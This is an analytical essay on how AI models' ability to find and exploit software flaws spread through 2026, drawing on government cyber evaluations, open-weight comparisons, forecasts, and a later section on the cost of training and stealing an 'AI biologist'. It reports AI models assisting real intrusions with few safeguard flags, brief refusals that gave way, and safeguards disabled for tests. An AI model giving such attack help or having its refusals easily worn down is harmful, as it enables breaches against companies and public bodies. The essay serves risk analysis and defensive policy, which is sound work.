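On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it kept off general sale mainly because of the model's skill at attacking software. It is fairly clear how that skill has spread among AI companies and open-weight developers in the eight months since, but much less is known about its spread among criminals and governments.

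### What Anthropic announced

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is working code that uses the flaw to attack. Models could find vulnerabilities before Mythos. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found over 500 in open-source software after its release in February. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

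The bigger change was in Claude Mythos's ability to build exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, cite this ability as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. Their greatest concern in internal testing was that it could turn flaws into complete attacks.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack across a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. According to IAPS, it failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control network.

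The capability first appeared by April 7 at the latest, since Anthropic had tested the model internally before then. Much of the early evidence came from Anthropic, including *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes the model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks".

### Project Glasswing and the price of a search

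Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners were mostly large technology companies, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

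Anthropic charged participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos. IAPS estimates that the model costs about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, and doubts that independent researchers would spend thousands of dollars searching for flaws in open-source projects that pay little or nothing for reports.

A single attack attempt costs much less than a broad search. A long run of The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, so it would cost about $425 with Mythos Preview, at five times the price. With three successes in ten attempts, the expected cost of a success would be about $1,400. This is slightly above the $1,000 budget of an amateur on RAND's scale and well within a lone professional's $10,000, so the main barrier for most of these people was access rather than price.

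Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a later model at prices starting from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, just under a third of Mythos Preview's launch price. Users who can pay for more tokens still have an advantage. In AISI's tests, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%.

### How access widened

The first rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, appeared within weeks, also in April. It was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Both companies had probably been approaching the same ability independently, and Anthropic got there slightly earlier, since OpenAI could hardly have copied Mythos Preview in that time.

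On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with guardrails that send high-risk security requests to a safer model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable both models. The government had lifted the order by the time SC Media published *More Mythos-like models are coming*, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. OpenAI likewise limited that model's strongest cyber abilities to vetted users.

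Glasswing grew to roughly 200 organisations after Anthropic invited about 150 more in over fifteen countries. On October 6, Anthropic announced three levels of access for qualifying security professionals (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). They get its most capable models, with fewer of their security requests blocked.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
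| April 7 | Glasswing partners | Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
| April | OpenAI | Its own GPT-5.5 |
| June 9 | The public, with an interruption | Fable 5, with safeguards |
| Mid-June | Anyone with enough chips | GLM-5.2, a weaker open-weight model |
| Late July | Anyone with enough chips | Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model |
| October 6 | Qualifying security professionals | Anthropic's best models, with fewer blocks |

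This list leaves out the unauthorised users who reportedly reached Mythos through an outside vendor and so had no wait at all.

### AISI's July study of open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how long defenders have before an open-weight model offers the same abilities without the same safeguards. It based the estimate on DeepSeek V4-Pro and on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. AISI considered these the two models most likely to lead the open-weight field in cyber capability when they came out.

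The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 apprentices, 19 practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI used 70 tasks to include results from older models, but the comparisons were the same on its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens.

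The second part tested the models on simulated networks, mainly The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and overall got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

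AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Long run on a simulated network | $85 (Opus 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| Short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
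| Short task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

These costs use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so users may pay a different amount. Safeguards had little effect on the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but its refusals never lasted long.

The longer lag on simulated networks might mean that open-weight models are weaker than they look on short tests. Clark (2026) interprets it this way in *Import AI 465*, suggesting that open-weight models sometimes lack the best closed models' ability to generalise. AISI was more cautious because it had only a few simulated networks and couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked a security skill or had lost track of a long task.

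AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. More importantly for a timeline, the study measured how quickly open-weight models had matched models released up to February. AISI warned that that pace did not predict how long they would take to match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

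GLM-5.2 was already a cheap way to search for some kinds of flaw. The security company Semgrep tested models on one common flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see something. On a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model in the test, Opus 4.6, scored 37%. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found, roughly an eighth of what a frontier model cost.

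The Claude models Semgrep tested for its write-up, "We have Mythos at home", were versions of Opus, not Mythos. Semgrep co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was generating working exploits at scale, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". He also said that in Semgrep's tests, the software that directs a model to the right parts of a program had made more difference than the choice of model.

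Government tests soon supported Dennison's distinction. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 in July before Moonshot published the model's weights. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading US models' average as 76%. On average, those models produced the most serious kind of exploit for 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

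UK AISI and CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. They concluded that it could attack small, vulnerable company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. Kimi K3, the first open-weight model to finish the simulation, came less than four months after Mythos Preview. In independent tests, the security company Irregular also found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on a harder set of problems (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

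Distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at building exploits. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced attack requests, so a developer who collected Fable's answers would get many examples of programming but very few of exploits. If The Decoder is right about this, the safeguards that block individual attackers also keep the most dangerous skills out of the outputs that imitators train on.

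That protection didn't stop developers from teaching models the skills in other ways. On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Z.ai had trained the model on security tasks in controlled environments. A developer with a good general model could therefore improve its cyber ability in about two months, without paying to train a new model from scratch.

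Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own results for its model GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it ranked third among the models Z.ai tested, behind those two. If Z.ai used the public version of Fable 5, guardrails may have lowered that model's score. Z.ai is known for publishing model weights, but it initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 out of caution about the model's cyber ability.

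Epoch AI later tested whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits from published fixes. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the change can become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each (Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). In a similar test, Mythos Preview had built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*.

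The two tests used different sets of fixes, so the results don't show which model is better. Starting from a published fix is also easier than starting from nothing, because the fix helps locate the flaw. But Dennison's statement, which fitted the evidence in early summer, no longer holds for this kind of exploit. At $1,000 per exploit, the operating cost is also within an amateur's budget.

### Whether an open-weight model has caught up

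As of early December 2026, no published test clearly shows an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview across cyber tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, is level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so it matches the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

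Newer open-weight models are stronger in general, but the case of Kimi K3 shows that general strength is weak evidence of exploit ability. Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in November.

| Ability | First closed model | Open-weight model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks at Opus 4.6's level | Opus 4.6, February | GLM-5.2, June | 4 months |
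| The Last Ones, at least one success in ten | Mythos Preview, April | Kimi K3, July | Under 4 months |
| The Last Ones, three successes in ten | Mythos Preview, April | No published match | Almost 8 months so far |
| Working exploits from published Firefox fixes | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | At least 4 months from April, on different tests |

Each model had only ten runs, so the difference between one success and three could easily be chance. Kimi K3's lower average progress, 17 steps against 22, is better evidence that it was still behind.

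The best closed models have meanwhile moved well beyond Mythos Preview. On December 1 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a successful attack on a hardened network took GPT-6 Astra a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both costs are below the estimated $1,400 for a successful attack on a weak network with Mythos Preview in April.

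The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' security features, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

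If the lag of four to seven months applies here too, open-weight models could solve Zero Energy between April and July 2027, counting from AISI's report. The window would be earlier if counted from when GPT-6 Astra first had the ability.

### How the forecasts turned out

Most forecasters added the usual lag to Mythos Preview's date. IAPS used an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones. It concluded that adversaries could reach Opus 4.6's level by September 2026 and Mythos's by November or sooner.

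On June 4, Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, said that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the warning that these models could soon have abilities like those of Mythos. Counting five to seven months from April 7 gives a range of early September to early November.

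Anthropic separately predicted that many other companies would develop models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. Counted from April 7, that period runs from October 2026 to April 2027.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Adversaries could reach Opus 4.6's level by September | Reached early, by June on short tasks and July on The Last Ones |
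| IAPS | Adversaries could reach Mythos's level by November or sooner | No published match |
| Strait | Open-source models perhaps five to seven months behind | Close to later measurements, but no published match for Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Many other companies within six to twelve months | OpenAI within a month; too early to judge "many" |

The seven-month estimate was only slightly too long for Opus 4.6, but it apparently failed for Mythos Preview, where it was too short. One likely reason is that Mythos Preview was a larger jump. A constant lag would mean that imitators need the same time to copy every advance, but an unusual new skill can take longer. AISI was therefore right to warn in July about extending its own result.

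The failure may be small. IAPS also wrote "could" rather than "would", and it was forecasting what adversaries can do, which published tests may not show. For example, a state's unpublished model would not appear in a comparison of open-weight models.

### What attackers have done with AI

Attackers were using AI successfully before Mythos Preview. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of an operation. In early 2026 a single attacker reportedly used AI in a campaign against nine Mexican government organisations. According to IAPS, the attacker compromised hundreds of internal servers and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months.

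In June 2026, the security research group OALABS documented another case, in which a hacker with little skill used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to help break into at least 14 companies (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). His instructions were often vague, and Claude supplied much of the technical work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

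The attackers in the Chinese and OALABS cases used commercial models from leading US companies. None of the three cases is publicly known to have involved a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The cases show that AI-assisted attacks still happen during a preparation window for Mythos-level ability, because weaker models can already do a lot of damage to poorly defended targets.

The lack of similar cases with open-weight models is hard to interpret, because their developers have no records of private use to search. OALABS learned about the hacker only because he left his files on a hacked computer and OALABS received a copy. Investigators are therefore more likely to hear about misuse of closed models, even if attackers use both kinds equally.

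Attackers are also exploiting newly disclosed flaws sooner. The average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. IAPS thinks AI is probably contributing. But most of the drop came before Mythos Preview existed, so it doesn't measure that model's effect.

### The dispute over restricted access

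In proposing an adaptation buffer, Toner accepts that others will eventually get the capability. Containing it permanently would mean controlling more and more people and increasingly ordinary computers, so Toner values the delay mainly because defenders can use it.

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue more broadly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who has a capability becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses as well as bad ones. They recommend adding measures that avoid harmful use, defend against it when it happens, or remedy the damage. In cyber security, examples would be prosecuting criminals, fixing flaws and keeping backups.

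Glasswing fits both arguments fairly well, because it gave some defenders a head start. By late May its members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to SecureWorld. But many users are slow to install fixes. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed them at least once a month. An organisation that updates every quarter would have had two or three chances to install fixes since April.

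The head start also went mainly to large technology companies. IAPS noted that major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, did not appear to be included, although power grids and water systems depend on their products. It was unclear how much help would reach the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thought the restrictions were hurting defenders rather than attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written in June while Mythos was shut down, he argued that attackers had been wary of closed models because the companies kept records, which could expose the targets and methods of a whole operation. A criminal group could avoid that risk by running GLM-5.2 privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

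Saxe concluded that the government had denied defenders a closely monitored model just as attackers gained a good model that nobody could monitor. He wanted AI companies to give defenders and the firms that build their tools access to models, even if some attackers also got access. He expected criminals to start automating their attacks in earnest during 2026.

Uren reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. The OALABS hacker's requests looked like a legitimate security tester's, and a model can't distinguish the two without information about the user's intent. Stricter safeguards would therefore burden honest users without reliably stopping criminals. Uren called keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to focus on improving security.

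The test results count against part of this argument. In June, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models, and neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 produced an exploit of the most serious kind in the joint tests. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore denied attackers a capability they could not yet get from a model they could download. Saxe and Uren's argument is stronger for routine hacking, where a weaker model is often good enough.

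Saxe's claim about attackers' fear of exposure is also uncertain. The OALABS hacker made more than 1,000 visits to monitored services, so the risk of being recorded did not deter everyone. A commenter on Saxe's essay was surprised that criminals had made so little use of DeepSeek's earlier V4 models, and suggested that large models are still difficult to set up. If so, the need for chips and technical skill was still holding some attackers back after the weights became free.

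Others disagree about whether open-weight models help defenders enough to justify the risk. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped that attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos replies that this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can.

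Hospitals are a difficult case for Saxe's proposal too, because access to a better model does not give them the staff to install fixes. They need the extra time that restriction gives them as well as the tools that wider access would provide. Anthropic's October programme partly addresses Saxe's objection by giving more defenders its strongest models while still checking who they are.

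## A forecast for an AI biologist

In *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* (November 2025), Felix Choussat forecast the cost of training an AI that nobody has built yet, one whose scientific advice matches a human expert's in every field, including biology. Forecasting the spread of hacking skill like Mythos's is easier, because systems with that skill already exist. Choussat expects a leading laboratory to be able to afford the training run by the early 2030s. In his scenario for 2035, a start-up trains such a system after raising $110 million. He expects the cost to fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of the 2030s.

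All three dates depend on an estimate that the training run needs 10^35 FLOP, ten billion times as much as GPT-4's. Choussat attributes the estimate to two researchers at Epoch AI. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to estimate how much computation a model needs before its writing passes for a human expert's.

### How much text a judge needs

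Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. The reverse isn't true, since a program can be excellent at Go and still play in a way no human would. Imitating experts may therefore be harder than matching their skill, so the computation needed to imitate them is an upper bound on the computation needed to match them.

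A hypothetical judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a scientist or a model wrote it. The judge starts at even odds and stops when 90% sure. The better the model, the more text the judge has to read. Choussat compares this to testing whether a coin is biased. It takes 168 flips to detect a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, but more than 16,000 if it lands heads 51%.

To connect the judge's task to computing power, Barnett and Besiroglu use a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average:

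L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge. For 90% certainty, the equations reduce to roughly

k = 1.76 × s / (L − E)

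where k is the number of tokens the judge has to read and s is how many times more text a human needs than an ideal judge. As Liu, in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, notes, halving the removable part of the loss doubles how long the model can hold out.

The values of k and s are educated guesses. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes both from a poll of Epoch's researchers. The middle value for s is 53. For k, the researchers started from the length of a scientific paper and settled on a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale.

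With Epoch AI's constants, L − E is about 0.004 for a model trained with 10^35 FLOP. An ideal judge would need about 440 tokens to identify the model, and a human judge about 23,000. The human figure is close to the midpoint for k, which is where the 10^35 comes from. For GPT-4, trained with 10^25 FLOP, a human judge would need about 700 tokens, the length of a short blog post.

Small changes to these guesses greatly change the computation required. A model needs about three million times as much computation to hold out ten times as long. If human judges are only ten times slower than an ideal judge, rather than 53, the requirement rises about 50,000-fold.

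In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the post that introduced the method, Barnett gives a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP and a hard upper bound of 10^40. Choussat's figure is at the top of that central range. He calls it the most likely requirement in his main text but an upper bound in a footnote. The footnote's description is closer to what the method can support. In the same footnote, he points out that human scientists learn to write papers without reading billions of them, so better algorithms should need far less computation.

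The method also relies on constants that DeepMind measured on internet text, and these may differ for scientific writing. One commenter on Barnett's post objected that scientists need experiments to check whether their ideas are true. Barnett agreed that science takes much more than thinking well, and he thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. In a review, Sempere described the method's output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, since it holds only if the scaling formula does.

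The formula is also in doubt. According to Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, Epoch AI tried to replicate DeepMind's result and found inconsistencies in the data. Correcting them makes the forecast dates earlier.

### From operations to dollars

Epoch AI assumes that a $5,000 processor delivered 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, counting all the work it does before its owner replaces it. At that price, 10^35 FLOP would have cost $250 quadrillion, about 2,000 times the world's annual economic output.

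Choussat estimates that the effective computation a dollar buys roughly triples each year. He starts with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and discounts it by about a third, because progress in one area of AI doesn't always carry over to another. If the discount applies to the exponent, as it does in Epoch AI's model, algorithms contribute about a 2.1-fold gain. Multiplying that by a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in chips gives a total of roughly three.

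In the table, the 2023 price falls threefold each year, with no limit on how far it can drop. The third column uses a lower requirement of 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP, from an adjustment in Epoch AI's model.

| Year | Cost of 10^35 FLOP | Cost of 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP | Choussat's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $4.2 trillion | $5.9 billion | Affordable for a leading laboratory |
| 2035 | $470 billion | $650 million | Within reach of a start-up with $110 million |
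| 2039 | $5.8 billion | $8 million | Single-digit millions |

Choussat's dates don't follow from assuming the full 10^35 FLOP. If the cost of that much compute falls threefold each year, it would not reach $110 million until about 2042. To reach that price by 2035, the cost would have to fall sixfold each year.

Choussat's limits on future progress make the mismatch worse. He says gains level off at about 250-fold for hardware and 10,000-fold for algorithms. If those are the total gains, they multiply to 2.5 million, and 10^35 FLOP can never cost less than $100 billion.

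In Epoch AI's model, however, the 250-fold limit covers only the gains from specialising chips for AI. Ordinary chip improvements come on top. If these add 1.3-fold a year, and both limits have been reached by 2039, the cost could be as low as $1.5 billion, which is still more than 100 times Choussat's forecast.

The adjustment behind the third column probably explains most of the difference. Because the judge's test gives an upper bound, Epoch AI moves its estimates closer to 10^25, the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying the gap between the exponents by 5/7. For 10^35, the gap shrinks from 10 to about 7.1, which lowers the requirement to about 10^32.1, or 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP.

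Choussat doesn't mention this step, but his dates fit it fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, and the central estimate in its appendix is that this cost grows 63% a year. At that rate, a leader would spend about $8 billion on a run in 2033, more than the $5.9 billion required. The start-up's date fits worst, because the price would not fall to $110 million until the second half of 2036.

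A cost in the single-digit millions of dollars also depends on Epoch AI's treatment of chips. If total gains stopped at 2.5 million-fold, the lower requirement would always cost at least about $140 million. Adding ordinary chip improvements brings the minimum in 2039 down to around $2 million. Choussat's chart probably includes these improvements too, because he says its curve starts to flatten in 2040, whereas a threefold yearly gain would pass 2.5 million-fold in 2036.

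### How far to trust the dates

If the fall is threefold each year, each tenfold change in the requirement moves every date by 2.1 years. Barnett's central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP therefore gives dates spread over more than a decade. Epoch AI's own simulations of when someone will train an AI that transforms the economy are also uncertain, with a median of 2029 and an 80% range of 2025 to 2084.

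The time between when two actors can afford the training run is easier to estimate, because it is the same whether the run needs 10^30 or 10^35 FLOP. A price of $5.9 billion takes 3.6 years to fall to $110 million, or 2.2 years if costs fall sixfold a year. Choussat's forecast is therefore more useful for estimating how long defenders would have after the first such system than for predicting when it will appear.

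His limit on algorithmic progress may also be far too low. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* cites an estimate that training efficiency could still improve by 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, compared with Choussat's four. If algorithms improved by nine orders of magnitude and chips by 250-fold, even the full 10^35 FLOP could eventually cost as little as $1 million. The limit determines whether small groups can ever afford to train the system, but if progress stays at threefold a year, the price would not drop below $10 million until the mid-2040s.

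*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reran Epoch AI's model with estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose participants had radically different expectations from Epoch AI's for spending and algorithmic progress. The model still predicted transformative AI much sooner than the participants did, so they disagree with the method as well as the inputs.

### Stealing the system

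In Choussat's scenario, the start-up never intends to share its model. Hackers trick an executive into giving away login details, copy the weights and sell them. The model passes between buyers for several months until one leaks it to the public.

Such thefts become more likely as training gets cheaper and more companies hold the weights. If each company had a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in any year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft a year would be about 6% with three companies and 64% with 50. Real companies would differ in their security, and thieves would look for the least secure one, so the later companies to build the system could matter more to the risk than the first.

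The attack would also cost far less than training. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights describes five levels of security, matched to five kinds of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues budget about $1 million for a crime syndicate's operation, less than a hundredth of what the start-up raised. Choussat doubts that even OpenAI could reach the highest level without government help, because that level must withstand a state's best hackers. A start-up in a hurry would probably be much easier to steal from.

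There is little direct evidence on how often such thefts succeed. The best-known leak, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, is weak evidence because Meta had given the weights to outside researchers, so nobody needed to break in. Choussat acknowledges that no AI laboratory has yet been caught stealing a competitor's weights.

He compares a leaked model to a tool for breaking into Windows that hackers stole from the NSA and made public in 2017. The agency had warned Microsoft roughly a month before the leak, but Russian hackers still used the tool that summer in an attack that did over $10 billion of damage. Microsoft could issue a fix for the flaw, whereas a developer cannot fix or disable a stolen copy of its model.

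If the theft happened in 2035, anyone who obtained the leaked weights would have the system about four years before they could train one for a few million dollars. Defenders would have about two years instead of six, counting from a leading laboratory's first system in 2033.

Choussat puts little emphasis on companies publishing their models' weights on purpose. In the discussion of his previous article, *AI and Cheap Weapons*, he says he doesn't expect this to be the main danger, because falling training costs will spread the capability anyway. But individuals got models as good as GPT-3 and GPT-4 because developers published them, and open-weight models have recently been less than a year behind closed ones. With the same lag, an open-weight AI biologist could appear in 2034, before the theft in Choussat's scenario. Developers might hold back a model with dangerous biological skills, as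 Z.ai at first did with GLM-5.3 because of its cyber ability, but a forecast should include the possibility that one of them publishes it.

### Running a stolen copy

Choussat calculates the cost of training the system but not of running it. He says the weights would fit on a high-end thumb drive and a few powerful consumer graphics cards could run the leaked model. The DeepMind formula allows a rough check of these claims because it also gives the most efficient number of weights for a training run of a given size.

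| Training run | Weights | Memory at half a byte each | 32 GB cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^35 FLOP, with 2023 algorithms | 2.4 quadrillion | 1.2 million GB | About 38,000 |
| 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP, with algorithms 10,000 times better | 1.9 trillion | 970 GB | About 30 |

The first model would need a large data centre. The second would have fewer weights than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download. It would need about 30 cards, but if developers keep shrinking models at the rate that Xiao and colleagues measured, an equally capable model would fit on four within a year. The calculation assumes that better algorithms reduce model size as well as training cost, which may not be true.

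Generating text with the smaller model would be cheap. A model needs about two operations per weight for each token, so ten million tokens would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or $100 at 2023 chip prices. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at ten times the price, it would cost $1,000, the budget of an amateur on RAND's scale. Choussat's assumption about running costs is therefore reasonable for the smaller model but badly wrong for the larger one.

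### Advice and laboratory skill

Choussat's concern about an AI biologist depends on an argument from *AI and Cheap Weapons*. He believes expertise is the main barrier to biological weapons, because even small groups can afford the equipment and materials. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and Choussat thinks this was because its members poorly understood what they were working with.

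Expertise includes practical skill as well as knowledge. An AI can explain a procedure, but someone still has to carry it out, notice when it goes wrong and work out why. A model could write papers convincing enough to pass Barnett and Besiroglu's test without making an inexperienced reader any better at laboratory work.

The 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS describes tested this difference. Hong and colleagues, who published it in February 2026, randomly assigned inexperienced participants to have access to AI models or only the internet, then asked them to carry out a series of laboratory tasks. Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

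So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. A rough 95% interval for the odds of success with AI runs from one-fifth to three times the odds without it. The trial would have needed more than 600 participants to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. It is better evidence against a very large effect, such as the 4.7-fold increase CSIS describes in the odds of writing a feasible protocol. AI seems to help beginners less with laboratory work than with writing protocols.

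Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with models newer than the mid-2025 ones that Hong and colleagues used. Newer models might give better advice when an experiment fails, but they might help little if novices struggle mainly because they lack practice. Until someone repeats the trial with newer models, a forecaster should give a wide range for how long a lack of laboratory skill will hold novices back after they get access to a good model.

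Even people who could make a biological weapon may not want one. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that such weapons are rare partly because they are hard to make and partly because they work poorly as weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and can't protect their own side without giving the plan away. These drawbacks would deter most states and terrorist groups with political goals, but not a cult that wants to kill as many people as possible.

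### What developers say about their own models

AI companies set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and they report in documents called system cards whether a new model has reached them. In its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treats the model as having "High" capability in biology, a category for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI can treat a model as High and apply the safeguards without proof that a novice could succeed.

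Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) is more specific about who benefits, stating that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both companies were assessing their own products, though a developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate this kind of danger.

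These statements suggest that the danger will arrive before an AI equals a human expert. Such an AI still seems some way off. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test in November 2026 in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tried real tasks from the organisation's work, and none met its standard for employees. Yet by Anthropic's account, a model less capable than the one Choussat forecasts could already help some attackers significantly, seven years before the first date in his forecast.

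The preparation window may therefore have opened by June 2026 for a group with trained staff and a laboratory. Such a group would still need a version of the model without safeguards, which it could get by stealing the weights or waiting for an equivalent open-weight release. Novices could get one the same way, but they would still have to learn the laboratory work.

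## A worked timeline for AI that finds flaws in encryption

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two encryption methods. Few outsiders had this skill at the time, so a timeline for its spread must rely on estimates rather than records.

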